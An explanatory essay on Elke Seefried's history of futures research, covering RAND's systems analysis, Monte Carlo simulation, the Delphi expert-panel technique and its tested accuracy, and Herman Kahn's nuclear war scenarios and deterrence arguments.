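# Elke Seefried on RAND, Herman Kahn and the origins of technological forecasting

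## Seefried's history and the methods RAND started from

Futures research formed as a field in the 1960s, when scientists, engineers and social scientists in North America and Europe set out to forecast the long-term future, compare the many forms it could take, and help shape it. Governments and firms had long made forecasts, but the new field looked decades ahead at whole societies, and its members believed science could supply the methods. Many of those methods came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force.

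The German historian Elke Seefried, who holds a chair in modern history and cultures of knowledge at RWTH Aachen University, wrote the standard history of the field. She began the research at the University of Augsburg in 2008 or 2009 and finished it in early 2013 at the Institut für Zeitgeschichte in Munich, according to the institute's summary, *Futures*. She published an article in English, *Steering the Future*, in 2013 and the full book, *Zukünfte* ("Futures"), in 2015. The book won the prize that the German historians' association gives every two years for the best habilitation, the thesis that qualifies a German scholar for a professorship. *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024) is the revised and expanded English edition. West Germany is her national case study, and RAND appears as the place where much of the technique arose.

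Seefried argues that the Cold War, rapid technical change and the reform movements of the 1960s together produced futures research, whose practitioners wanted to change the present as well as describe the future. She also argues that their training, their politics and the society around them shaped what they accepted as knowledge of the future and how confident they were that experts could steer a society towards chosen goals.

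To study those background assumptions, Seefried borrows the term "thought style" from Ludwik Fleck, a physician who wrote about how scientific facts come into being. In 1935 Fleck defined it as a "directed perception", meaning that members of a research group share assumptions that direct what they notice and what they overlook. Seefried therefore asks what each futurist would have counted as evidence and where he learned to do so. This is a good way to explain why a forecaster trusted a method, but RAND's own papers are more helpful for judging whether the method deserved that trust.

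Seefried identifies three main thought styles, which she labels normative, empirical-positivist and critical-emancipatory. The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel represents the normative approach. He asked which futures were worth wanting, and doubted that anyone could know the future in the strict sense. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, represents the empirical-positivist approach, whose followers modelled forecasting on the natural sciences and hoped to measure and calculate the future. The writer Robert Jungk represents the critical-emancipatory approach. He wanted the people affected by a plan to take part in imagining the alternatives. Seefried does not treat the three approaches as strictly separate, and in her account even Kahn became less positivist after he had dealings with the Europeans.

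### How RAND arose

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems afterward. He put 10 million dollars of research money into a project at the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica. The project was called RAND, short for "research and development". According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design a spaceship that could circle the world, with a three-week deadline. The report was ready in May 1946, eleven years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

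The Air Force's statement of work asked for studies of air warfare that would recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities". In about 1955, a speaker for RAND told an Air Force audience that "preferred" was the key word and that RAND understood it roughly as an economist would. The preferred bomber is the one that does a given job most cheaply, or does the most for a given budget. Much of what followed was already present in that reading, since it turns a question about war into one about the best use of resources.

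RAND was advising the Air Force on which aircraft to buy while it was part of Douglas, an aircraft maker, and Seefried writes that it split off to be independent of the industry. It became a non-profit corporation on May 14, 1948, and the Air Force contract moved over from Douglas on November 1, according to *RAND Corporation* by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave RAND a million dollars in operating funds. The foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could branch out, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Atomic Energy Commission became a second large customer.

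RAND could start its own studies and turn down Air Force requests it thought unsuitable. *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, a magazine history in Invention & Technology, emphasizes this freedom, but Seefried thinks the contracts tied RAND to Cold War ways of thinking from the start. The address of about 1955 gives her view a little support. When the Air Staff drew up a list of long-range problems that suited RAND, RAND was already studying most of them or had them on its schedule. RAND's speaker presented this as a sign of good understanding between the two, but it also suggests that the researchers rarely needed to be told what the Air Force wanted to know.

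### From operations research to systems analysis

RAND started from operations research, the use of mathematics and statistics to make existing operations more efficient, which British and American scientists had developed during the war. Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, list typical problems, such as how many ships to put in a convoy, how far apart they should sail, and at what height to bomb. The equipment already existed and the aim was clear. They argue that civilian analysts did so well at this because much of the equipment in 1942 was new and nobody had experience with it. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar, by contrast, was forty years old, so an admiral could spend a lifetime learning to use such ships, and theory could add little to that experience.

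After the war RAND's analysts moved on to comparing whole military forces that would not exist for five, ten or even fifteen years. They called this systems analysis. Kahn and Mann wrote that it relates to operations research roughly as strategy relates to tactics. In operations research the analyst looked for the best way to reach a goal that somebody else had set, while in systems analysis he often had to help choose the goal.

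The economist Charles Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, uses some arithmetic to show how much harder this made things. A wartime analyst choosing a bomber formation for a raid on Germany took the planes, bombs, targets and enemy defences as given, and might have had two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. An analyst planning a bomber for ten years ahead can take none of these as given. Even if he ruthlessly cuts the problem down to ten variables, two possible values for each give 2<sup>10</sup> combinations, a little over a thousand, and four values give 4<sup>10</sup>, more than a million. No computer of the time could handle many such problems in full, and somebody would still have had to find the data for every case. So the analyst had to decide beforehand which variables mattered, mostly "by sheer judgment", and Hitch suspected that most failed analyses went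 wrong there.

Uncertainty grew in the same way. Suppose an analysis rests on ten guesses (whether allies will lend their airfields, say, or how high enemy fighters will fly) and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. Anyone who plans for the single most likely future is therefore planning for one that will almost certainly not happen. Hitch proposed inventing a system that would do tolerably well under several predictions instead of looking for the right one. His example was a bomber force that would normally fly from overseas bases but could refuel in the air and fly from the United States if it lost them. This approach is quite different from calculating the future, and it is probably the most durable idea in the paper.

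Seefried accepts that systems analysis had features that operations research had lacked or had only in outline: a longer time horizon, economists and social scientists on the team, and the use of computers. But she thinks RAND exaggerated the method's novelty by presenting it as a leap in the production of knowledge. People at MIT, at NASA and in industry were doing very similar work under names such as "systems engineering", or still calling it operations research.

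Statements by RAND staff support Seefried on the main point. Hitch told his audience that there was "no line of demarcation" between the two activities, and the speaker of about 1955 said that RAND used the name "for lack of a better name". But these quotations also make it hard to see the technical papers as advertising. The papers grew out of a course meant to make Air Force officers more critical customers, and Kahn and Mann admitted there that competent, honest people often did badly at systems analysis. Hitch and the speaker both made a larger claim, that a mixed team could combine the knowledge of many experts and reach results beyond the judgement of any one of them. If RAND oversold anything to the military, it was more likely this claim than the novelty of the mathematics. Neither Hitch nor the speaker gave a test of whether it was true.

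### Cybernetics, game theory and rational choice

Three bodies of theory lay behind the new methods, in Seefried's account, and each of them offered the forecaster something different.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to it through wartime work on a device that estimated where an enemy aircraft would be, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the temperature somebody has set, and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. Wiener held that living things and societies regulate themselves through similar flows of information. This idea was attractive for forecasting because a forecast no longer had to be right at the outset. Planners could act on it, watch what happened, and use the results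 to correct both forecast and plan. Seefried traces the whole vocabulary of steering to cybernetics, which Wiener named after the Greek word for a steersman. The weak point of the analogy is that a society has no agreed equivalent of the temperature set on a thermostat, so a forecaster who borrows the model has to get a target from somewhere.

Game theory deals with decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. John von Neumann, later a consultant to RAND, set it out with the economist Oskar Morgenstern during the war. The analyst lists each side's options, works out what each side gains or loses under every combination, and asks what a player should do, knowing that the opponent is reasoning the same way. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. A forecaster who assumes that the enemy also follows this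 rule can predict the enemy's move.

Hitch had little faith in game theory for large problems. He wrote that two sides in a real conflict almost never have exactly opposed interests, except perhaps at the lowest operational level. And since no opponent is completely wise, a player who follows the cautious rule misses chances to exploit mistakes. The mathematics also became unmanageable with more than a few variables. RAND's analysts tended to use actual games instead, with people playing the two sides. These games are part of the background to Kahn's later scenarios.

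Rational choice theory assumes an individual who knows the options, weighs costs against benefits and picks whatever best serves his or her own interest. Anyone who knows that person's options and preferences can in principle work out the decision in advance, so the theory looked like a tool for prediction. Much of it was developed at RAND, where, Seefried reports, most of the researchers were economists by the end of the 1950s. She adds that it also served politically as an American answer to Marxist collectivism. But preferences are hard to know. Hitch remarked that analysts could rarely put objective values on outcomes, and that some people play boldly while others play for safety. Two well-informed generals could therefore make different decisions from the same table of costs and benefits.

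### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation was the method RAND's mathematicians could apply most directly. It involves building a model of a process, running it many times with random inputs, and counting how often each outcome occurs. Von Neumann and others had developed it at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory because they needed to know how neutrons behave inside plutonium and could not simply run the experiment. Kahn used it at RAND in the 1950s to simulate American bombers attacking Soviet defences.

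An invented example shows the steps. Ten bombers set out, and each has a 0.6 chance of getting through, independently of the others.

1. Take a table of random digits from 0 to 9. Let the digits 0 to 5 mean that a bomber gets through and 6 to 9 that it does not, which gives each bomber its 0.6 chance.
2. Draw ten digits, one for each bomber. If they are 3, 8, 0, 5, 9, 2, 7, 7, 1 and 4, six bombers get through. That is one run.
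3. Draw ten more. If they are 9, 6, 2, 8, 7, 0, 6, 9, 4 and 8, only three get through.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and count how often each total comes up.

The average will be very close to six, which can be found without a simulation by multiplying ten by 0.6. The simulation is useful because it also shows the spread. Exactly six bombers get through in only about a quarter of the runs, and three or fewer in about 5.5 per cent. Suppose destroying the target takes at least four bombers. A planner who looks only at the average will expect every raid to succeed, but in the simulation about one in eighteen fails.

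The binomial distribution gives an exact answer for ten independent bombers, so no simulation is needed. Simulation becomes worthwhile when one event depends on another. In the exercise that Kahn and Mann gave to Air Force students, eight bombers and four escorts first had to cross an outer ring of defences, where each plane had a 0.51 chance of survival. The survivors then faced the guns around an airfield, where their chances depended on how many of them were left. On the first run, the random number 0.10 corresponded to two bombers crossing the outer ring, 0.33 to two escorts crossing with them, and 0.77 to one bomber reaching the airfield and destroying a fifth of the whole target system. Four such runs gave an average destruction of 23 per cent, which by chance was a little below the 29 per cent given by the full calculation.

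Kahn and Mann compared the result with the simple calculation from averages. They found that the simple method was "good enough" for choosing how to divide the budget between planes and bombs, and that it took about a tenth of the work. They added that where the two methods gave different figures for the damage done, errors in the model itself were probably larger than the difference.

In a companion paper, *Monte Carlo*, Kahn and Mann (1957) wrote that the Monte Carlo experimenter has "complete control of his sampling procedure". If he wants a green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes, and such an animal is possible, he can produce it at once, which a farmer cannot. They were discussing how to save computing time. Random error shrinks slowly as runs are added, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs unless the experimenter changes how he samples. For example,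 the chance of throwing a total of three with two fair dice is only 1 in 18. If he loads both dice so that one and two each come up a third of the time, totals of three turn up four times as often. He then divides his count by four to correct for the loading, and the error is less than half as large for the same number of throws. This control covers only the sampling, so it cannot show whether the model resembles the world.

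Seefried objects to RAND and other institutes extending simulation to strategy and politics. She argues that simulation suits the natural sciences because the conditions and laws that govern a neutron stay the same, whereas political and social life depends far more on particular historical situations and on individuals.

The result of the invented raid depends heavily on each bomber's assumed chance of getting through. If better enemy radar cuts that chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the share of raids in which three or fewer bombers get through rises from 5.5 per cent to about 38 per cent. A million runs with the old figure would not reveal this change, because more runs only make the estimate more precise for the chance assumed.

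RAND's analysts knew a version of this argument. Hitch wrote in 1955 that chance fluctuation, the kind of uncertainty that Monte Carlo handles, was "the least of our worries" in long-range problems, and that elaborate methods for it were likely to be "an expensive frill". An analyst can reply to him by rerunning the model with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and RAND did work through different contingencies in this way. That is a fair reply when the problem is an unknown number, but a weaker one to Seefried, who doubts that the relations in the model stay the same. For example, an analyst could vary every figure in a model of two hostile air forces without ever finding the case where the two governments make peace.

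Even the modest version of the exercise needs a starting figure such as 0.6. Physicists had measurements of neutron behaviour to work from, but nobody could measure how Soviet defences would perform in a war that had not happened, so the figure had to come from someone's judgement. In the early 1950s, a group at RAND was already testing the Delphi technique, a systematic way to collect such judgements.

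## The Delphi technique: forecasts from panels of experts

Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and philosopher at RAND, thought expert judgement could serve as scientific evidence if researchers collected it properly. According to Seefried, he earned his doctorate in Berlin under Hans Reichenbach, a leading logical empiricist. The logical empiricists wanted philosophy to meet the standards of physics and formal logic. Helmer, who was Jewish, fled Germany in 1934 and joined RAND in 1946.

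One doctrine of this school left little room for expert judgement. Carl Hempel and Helmer's former co-author Paul Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth. Her deduction is a prediction if she makes it before the eclipse and an explanation if she makes it afterwards. Social scientists have no such laws, so on this view they can hardly predict at all.

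Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, answered that explanation and prediction are not symmetrical outside the exact sciences. Economists, doctors and engineers work with "quasi-laws", which usually hold but allow exceptions. An explanation based on quasi-laws has to be more credible than its negation, whereas a prediction only has to be more credible than any comparable alternative. Suppose a government has a 40 per cent chance of raising taxes next year, a 35 per cent chance of leaving them unchanged and a 25 per cent chance of cutting them. A rise is then the best prediction, even though there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't happen.

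Predictions can rest on weaker evidence because they are held to a lower standard. Somebody who has watched a government for years knows things that the statistics don't show, such as which ministers can block a budget. Helmer and Rescher counted such background knowledge as evidence even when the expert could not fully explain it. Aligica (2003), in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*, likewise gives personal and tacit knowledge a major role in predictive arguments.

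This is a good reason to ask experts rather than give up on prediction, but it gives little support for planning around their answer. Even the best prediction can be more likely wrong than right, as Hitch had shown with his ten guesses. The argument also leaves open who counts as an expert, which Helmer (1967) admitted in *Analysis of the Future* was far from obvious.

Seefried's German edition dates the paper to 1953 and treats its argument as the basis of the Delphi technique. But Rescher (1997), in *H2O*, a history of the circle around Hempel, Helmer and Oppenheim, dates the work to 1954 and 1955. RAND issued the paper in 1958, a journal printed it in 1959, and RAND reissued it in 1960. Rescher also lists a November 1951 memorandum by Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey on a Delphi experiment. Dalkey and Helmer had therefore tried the technique before the paper offered a theoretical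 defence of it.

### How a Delphi works

Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) presented the technique as a remedy for the faults of committees. Studies of small groups had found that the person who talks most tends to sway the result, and that success in swaying a group is not significantly correlated with competence. Members also waste time on irrelevant material and feel pressure to compromise. The organisers of a Delphi therefore keep the answers anonymous, control what passes between the experts, and take a statistic as the group's opinion, so the experts do not have to agree.

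An invented panel of seven experts, who have to say when a certain machine will become available, shows the usual four rounds:

1. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The answers are 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020 and "never".
2. The organisers put the answers in order. The middle one, 1990, is the median. The second and sixth, 1980 and 2020, are the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The organisers send these three figures to the panel and invite everyone to revise. Anyone who still answers outside the range from 1980 to 2020 has to give a reason.
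3. The expert who chose 1975 writes that a prototype already works. The one who chose "never" writes that nobody will pay for the machine. The organisers pass on both reasons without names, and the experts revise again. Those who stay outside the latest range have to explain why the opposing argument did not persuade them.
4. The organisers circulate these replies and ask for final answers, which are 1980, 1985, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2005 and "never". The median is still 1990, but the quartiles are now 1985 and 2005.

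The median is a sensible choice here because a date such as 1990 cannot be averaged with "never". In the example, the median has stayed the same while the range has shrunk from forty years to twenty. A client who sees only the final figures will think the panel is fairly confident and will not learn that one member expects the machine never to arrive.

Helmer observed that when people had to justify an extreme answer, those without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their answers. He regarded this as a merit. But because only the outliers have to defend themselves, the procedure keeps some of the pressure to conform, even though it stops the most vocal people from dominating.

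### The bombing experiment

Seefried's main text credits Delphi to a team around Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon. This leaves out Dalkey, who wrote the 1951 memorandum with Helmer and is listed first on the published account. Gordon was a RAND consultant when he and Helmer ran a much larger study in the 1960s.

RAND had earlier tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which it could check within a day. The first Delphi study, which Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963 as *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, dealt with a question whose answer nobody could check. They asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose targets in American industry, and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output by a given amount. According to a news account, the experts' estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs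 at first and from 167 to 360 after five rounds of questions.

The estimates converged sharply, but that is not evidence that the right number lay between 167 and 360. A more solid by-product of the experiment came from the experts' replies, which showed how they had reached their figures. Dalkey recalled that this provided the outline of a model of strategic bombing, which others later worked out in detail.

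### The long-range study of 1964

The study that made Delphi famous, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), looked up to fifty years ahead. It used six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 completed ones per round.

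Of the 82 respondents, 35 worked at RAND and 7 more consulted for it, so just over half came from one institution. This supports Seefried's point that a research group's assumptions can direct what it sees. But the outsiders included Bertrand de Jouvenel, Seefried's main example of the normative approach, whom Gordon and Helmer thanked for his help.

The organisers also shaped the results. They drew a list of 49 possible breakthroughs from the science panel's first answers. After the second round, they judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten of these, and they picked 17 of the other 39 for further questions. They also listed military uses for some of the civilian forecasts, which they presented as their own speculation. For cheap oral contraceptives, they suggested secretly dosing an enemy's water supply. These suggestions are a good example of the Cold War thinking that Seefried finds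 at RAND.

The table compares some of the panels' forecast dates with what happened. The date for the machine that passes IQ tests comes from Helmer's 1967 paper, and the rest come from Gordon and Helmer.

| Development | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat completed one in 1969 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers supplied figures, but people still made most of the decisions |
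| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial fusion power station exists yet |
| Machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1985–2000 | Nothing came close before the language models of the 2020s |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Nobody can do this reliably |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Each vaccine still protects against particular diseases |
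| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors reported a first clear success in 2000 |

The satellite and gene-therapy dates are impressive. Most of the other dates were far too early, but the panels also predicted some things too late. Gordon and Helmer listed newspapers reproduced in the home among the things conceivable by 2100, but people were already reading newspapers on home computers in the 1990s.

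Some items were too vague to score. The science panel gave 1975 as its median for "reliable weather forecasts", and the organisers announced a consensus that these would come within 5 to 35 years. Forecasts have improved steadily since, but they didn't become reliable in any particular year.

The space forecasts best illustrate how experts can agree and still be wrong. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the quartiles were remarkably close together for events in the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. Astronauts did land on the Moon in 1969. But the combined forecast for 1984 included a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and the one for 2000 had people landing on Mars. The specialists had relied on the same plans, so their forecasts failed together when governments stopped paying for those plans.

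The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The real figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Seefried gives the panel's median for 2050 as 7 billion, a number the world passed in 2011, and the United Nations now expects well over 9 billion by then. The panel deliberately forecast slower growth than the trend, mainly because its members expected people to accept birth control. They were right that growth would slow, but they expected it to happen too soon. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year at the time. Starting from the panel's base of 3.1 billion, that rate gives about 6.4 billion in 2000, which is closer than the panel's forecast, but over 17 billion in 2050, which is much further off.

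The war panel gave probabilities instead of dates. Its median estimate in January 1964 was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and a 20 per cent chance within 25 years. (The report's summary gives the second figure as 25 per cent.) Seefried writes that 25 per cent of the respondents expected such a war, but the figure is the panel's median estimate of the probability. No such war came, which was the likelier outcome under a 20 per cent forecast, so the outcome is very weak evidence about the panel's skill.

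### Agreement and accuracy

One item from the science panel shows how hard it is to interpret convergence. The organisers asked when drugs that control personality would be widely used. The panel's median was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Between the third and fourth rounds the quartiles narrowed from 1980–2033 to 1980–2000. Panellists may have changed their minds, but the organisers had also reworded the question during the study because they thought the original was ambiguous, and the panel's membership had partly changed. Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the shift came from the new wording.

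Testing whether convergence brings a group closer to the truth requires questions with known answers. Dalkey ran such tests at RAND in 1968 and reported them in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969). He paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasonable guess. The groups had between 11 and 30 members, and a typical session had twenty questions. After each round, Dalkey told the students the median and quartiles of their answers.

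The answers converged strongly, but accuracy improved much less. Of 220 group medians, 89 moved closer to the truth in the second round, 51 moved further away and 80 did not change. Improvements made up about 64 per cent of the medians that changed, more than chance would easily produce, and 40 per cent of all 220.

Dalkey also identified the source of much of the improvement. The students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the group holds firm and averages 120, while the other half is willing to change and averages 200, so the whole group averages 160. If the second half moves halfway towards that figure, to 180, the group's average falls to 150, which is closer to the truth although nobody has learned a new fact. This depends on the stubborn members knowing more than the others. That was true of the students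 on average, but in a forecast for thirty years ahead the most stubborn expert may just be the one most attached to a project.

The group median influenced the students much more than the true answer did. For a given spread of answers, the error was larger in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Anyone who takes a narrow final range as a sign of accuracy will therefore be overconfident, and this applies to the bombing experiment too.

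His other tests raised doubts about particular parts of the procedure:

- **Reasons.** Asking the outliers for reasons and passing these on did not make the groups more accurate. Helmer had supposed that convincing arguments brought about the agreement on the IQ machine, and this result counts against him. It is not decisive, because a student's reasons for a guess about African telephones are probably worth less than an engineer's reasons for a date.
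- **Feedback.** Students who simply answered again, without seeing the group's figures, did not improve overall. In an earlier experiment, however, a group without feedback had done as well as a group with it, which suggested that much of the benefit came from thinking again.
- **Self-rating.** Helmer had reported in 1967 that business forecasts improved in about two thirds of cases when he used only the experts who rated themselves most competent on the question. Dalkey's students gave no such result. But the average self-rating of a whole group did help to show which of its answers to trust.

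In one experiment comparing Delphi with ordinary discussion, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that could be chance. Dalkey also cited a doctoral study by Robert Campbell, in which Delphi groups forecast economic indices more accurately than other groups in 13 cases and less accurately in 2. These were real forecasts, though only short-range ones.

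In 1974 Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, attacked the whole Delphi method. He measured it against the standards that American psychologists had set for tests and questionnaires, and found that it failed on sampling, reliability and validity, among other things. He argued that organisers had no systematic way of choosing experts, and that the answers of experts and laymen were often indistinguishable. He thought Delphi presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, and that group suggestion produced much of the agreement.

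Dalkey's figures support Sackman on that last point, since the students moved towards the median much more readily than towards the truth. The complaint about experts is also strong, and Helmer had partly conceded it. Sackman's general standard is more debatable. A psychological test has to measure something about the person who takes it, but forecasts from a badly made questionnaire can still be useful if they are more accurate than those from other methods. Dalkey had at least tried to measure this accuracy, but he used almanac questions, and he admitted that long-range forecasting might be worse than opinion and closer to speculation. In 1967, when Delphi was already well known, he knew of no specific policy decision that anyone had explicitly used it to support.

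Later research has mostly supported Dalkey on the narrow question. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and simplified versions of the procedure, so they are weak evidence about panels of specialists looking decades ahead. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured ways of combining opinions. Much of the benefit may come simply from collecting anonymous guesses before anyone speaks and taking the median. In Dalkey's comparison with discussion groups, that median would have been more accurate than the consensus the groups reached by talking.

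## Herman Kahn's scenarios, from nuclear war to The Year 2000

Herman Kahn tried to work out the steps by which one event might lead to another, which the dates and probabilities in a Delphi study do not show. He came from a poor family of Polish immigrants in New Jersey, studied physics and applied mathematics, and joined RAND in 1947. He worked on an unsuccessful project to build a nuclear aircraft engine, and for the Livermore laboratory, which was developing the hydrogen bomb. In the McCarthy years the FBI barred him from top-secret work such as nuclear research because of his contacts with people on the left. Seefried gives this as one reason he moved to strategy and then to civil defence, where he wrote his scenarios of nuclear war.

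### War games and scenarios

RAND's staff disagreed on how to study a conflict with the Soviet Union. In the mid-1950s its mathematicians and social scientists designed competing versions of a "Cold War Game", according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political war games. The mathematicians had to turn human behaviour into figures for game theory tables, but they never found any that were both useful and accurate. The social scientists answered with a political game, which spread to universities and the State Department.

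Seefried writes that soldiers and diplomats had always used scenarios, but that in the 1950s scenarios became systematic and were based on game theory. The failure of the mathematical game suggests that game theory mattered less than she implies. Kahn's scenarios still worked out how each side would reply to the other's last move, but that can be done without numbers. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls scenario planning a "non-calculative technique".

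Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, compares Kahn's scenarios to the plot summary of a play or film, and to imaginary war games. An invented example shows how to build one:

1. Choose the few factors that matter most, such as how much warning American bombers get, how many people have shelters, and whether each government can still communicate after an attack.
2. Set a starting event. Soviet troops close the roads to West Berlin and fire on an American column.
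3. Follow each side's moves to the end of the war. The United States starts to evacuate its cities. Soviet leaders think it is about to attack, and they bomb American airfields but spare the cities. The surviving American bombers hit Soviet airfields, and the president offers a truce. The Soviet leaders accept.
4. Change one assumption and start again. If the first Soviet strike cuts the president's communications, nobody can offer the truce, and the war spreads to the cities.

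The two versions differ only in whether some cables and radios survive, so a planner might protect these before buying more bombers. Kahn similarly argued that knowing how a war was going would not help anyone run it better unless they had prepared for negotiation beforehand. He wanted analysts to "think a war right through to its termination", and to do this for many possible wars. Any single sequence is very unlikely, for the reason Hitch gave with his ten guesses, but a weakness that appears in several is probably worth fixing.

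Kahn and Mann called a conclusion of this kind a "considered opinion", meaning that its author sets out the reasoning so that others can check it. They distinguished it from an intuitive judgement, whose grounds stay hidden, and from a scientific fact, where other people can repeat the steps and get the same answer. A scenario is at best a considered opinion, and they acknowledged that such an opinion could at worst be a "misleading rationalization of a prejudged position". In the invented example, the Soviet leaders accept the truce only because the author thinks they would.

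In another 1957 RAND paper, on war gaming, Kahn and Mann claimed more boldly that analysts might use a realistic war game to predict at least parts of the future "quite accurately". They also warned that the future was uncertain and that a war game was no oracle. The two statements are compatible because the first rested on the idea that existing constraints largely determine some parts of the future. A bomber's range, for example, limits which targets it can reach, whoever is in command. Analysts can learn from a game that the bombers will run out of fuel on the way home, but a game is much less help in predicting whether a Soviet premier will back down.

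Seefried takes the claim as a sign of Kahn's almost unlimited trust in scientific method. She also cites his remark about the Monte Carlo experimenter's "complete control", but that remark was only about random sampling, so it is weak evidence for her reading. The words "quite accurately" are better evidence, since nobody at RAND had shown how to check such accuracy. Seventeen years later, Brewer (1974) assessed games as a forecasting tool for RAND in *Gaming* and still listed validation methods among the subjects that needed research.

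### Deterrence and improbable wars

Kahn developed his scenarios partly as an argument against massive retaliation, NATO's policy since the Korean War of answering any attack on the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons. Kahn thought the Soviets could easily see through this threat. If they seized West Berlin, the president would have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war in which millions of Americans would die, and the Soviets could guess which he would prefer.

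The remedy was to prepare for different cases separately. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished three kinds of deterrence. The first prevents a direct attack on the United States. The second uses the threat of strategic war to prevent other extremely provocative acts. The third prevents smaller aggressions by using limited action, military or otherwise, to make them unprofitable. A country that relies on massive retaliation alone must use the same threat in all three cases, and that threat is less believable when the provocation is smaller.

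Civil defence mattered to this argument because a government that can protect its people can threaten war more credibly. Alan Shuttleworth mocked the idea in *Closed System*, a review in the New Left Review. He agreed that good civil defence would prevent total devastation, and added that if everyone moved to the moon, a nuclear war on earth would cause very few casualties. The joke is fair insofar as the argument depends on how much protection is possible and what it costs, but that is a reason to estimate the casualties, as Kahn was doing.

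Kahn and Mann also wanted war games to cover situations that were improbable but would be extremely important if they occurred. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to follow a familiar strategy. Anyone who studied only the most likely course of each year would always plan for peace, even though a small yearly risk of war adds up over time. The speaker who introduced Kahn in a broadcast lecture, *Herman Kahn*, repeated one of his calculations, in which a risk of 1 in 50 grows to about 50 per cent by the year 2000. If the 1 in 50 is a yearly risk, the chance of 33 years without a nuclear war is 0.98<sup>33</sup>, or about 0.51, which leaves a 49 per cent chance of at least one.

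### The charge of cynicism

Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him notorious. One of its tables pairs American death tolls with the time the economy would need to recover, from one year after 2 million deaths to a hundred years after 160 million. James Newman, reviewing the book in Scientific American, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005). Five years after the book came out, a writer in The New York Review of Books introduced Kahn as Dr. Strangelove.

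Seefried calls Kahn's way of weighing possible wars functionalist and even cynical. According to her, he thought it better to lose 40 million Americans in a nuclear war, with the rest living in freedom, than to lose the Cold War. She objects that he treated freedom as an absolute value and the Cold War as a contest in which any gain for one side was a loss for the other.

Kahn argued that refusing to think about nuclear war does not prevent it. The Hudson Institute's *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, an adaptation of his 1962 book, lists three objections he had met: that nobody should think about these problems in a detailed and rational way, that only the military or the government should do so, in secret, and that the public should not see the results. He also addressed the fear that such work makes planners callous. In the book he compared nuclear war to forced prostitution in Victorian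 England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people could not discuss it.

This is a good defence of counting the dead. *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005), a Times Higher Education review of a book about Kahn, explains that his work on civil defence, his special subject, required him to estimate casualties. Nobody can decide whether shelters are worth building without estimating how many people would die with and without them. But the defence does not answer Seefried's second objection. The claim that 40 million deaths are preferable to losing the Cold War is a moral judgement, which scenarios cannot establish. The recovery times are also much too exact, since no country had ever recovered from a nuclear war.

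### The Hudson Institute and alternative futures

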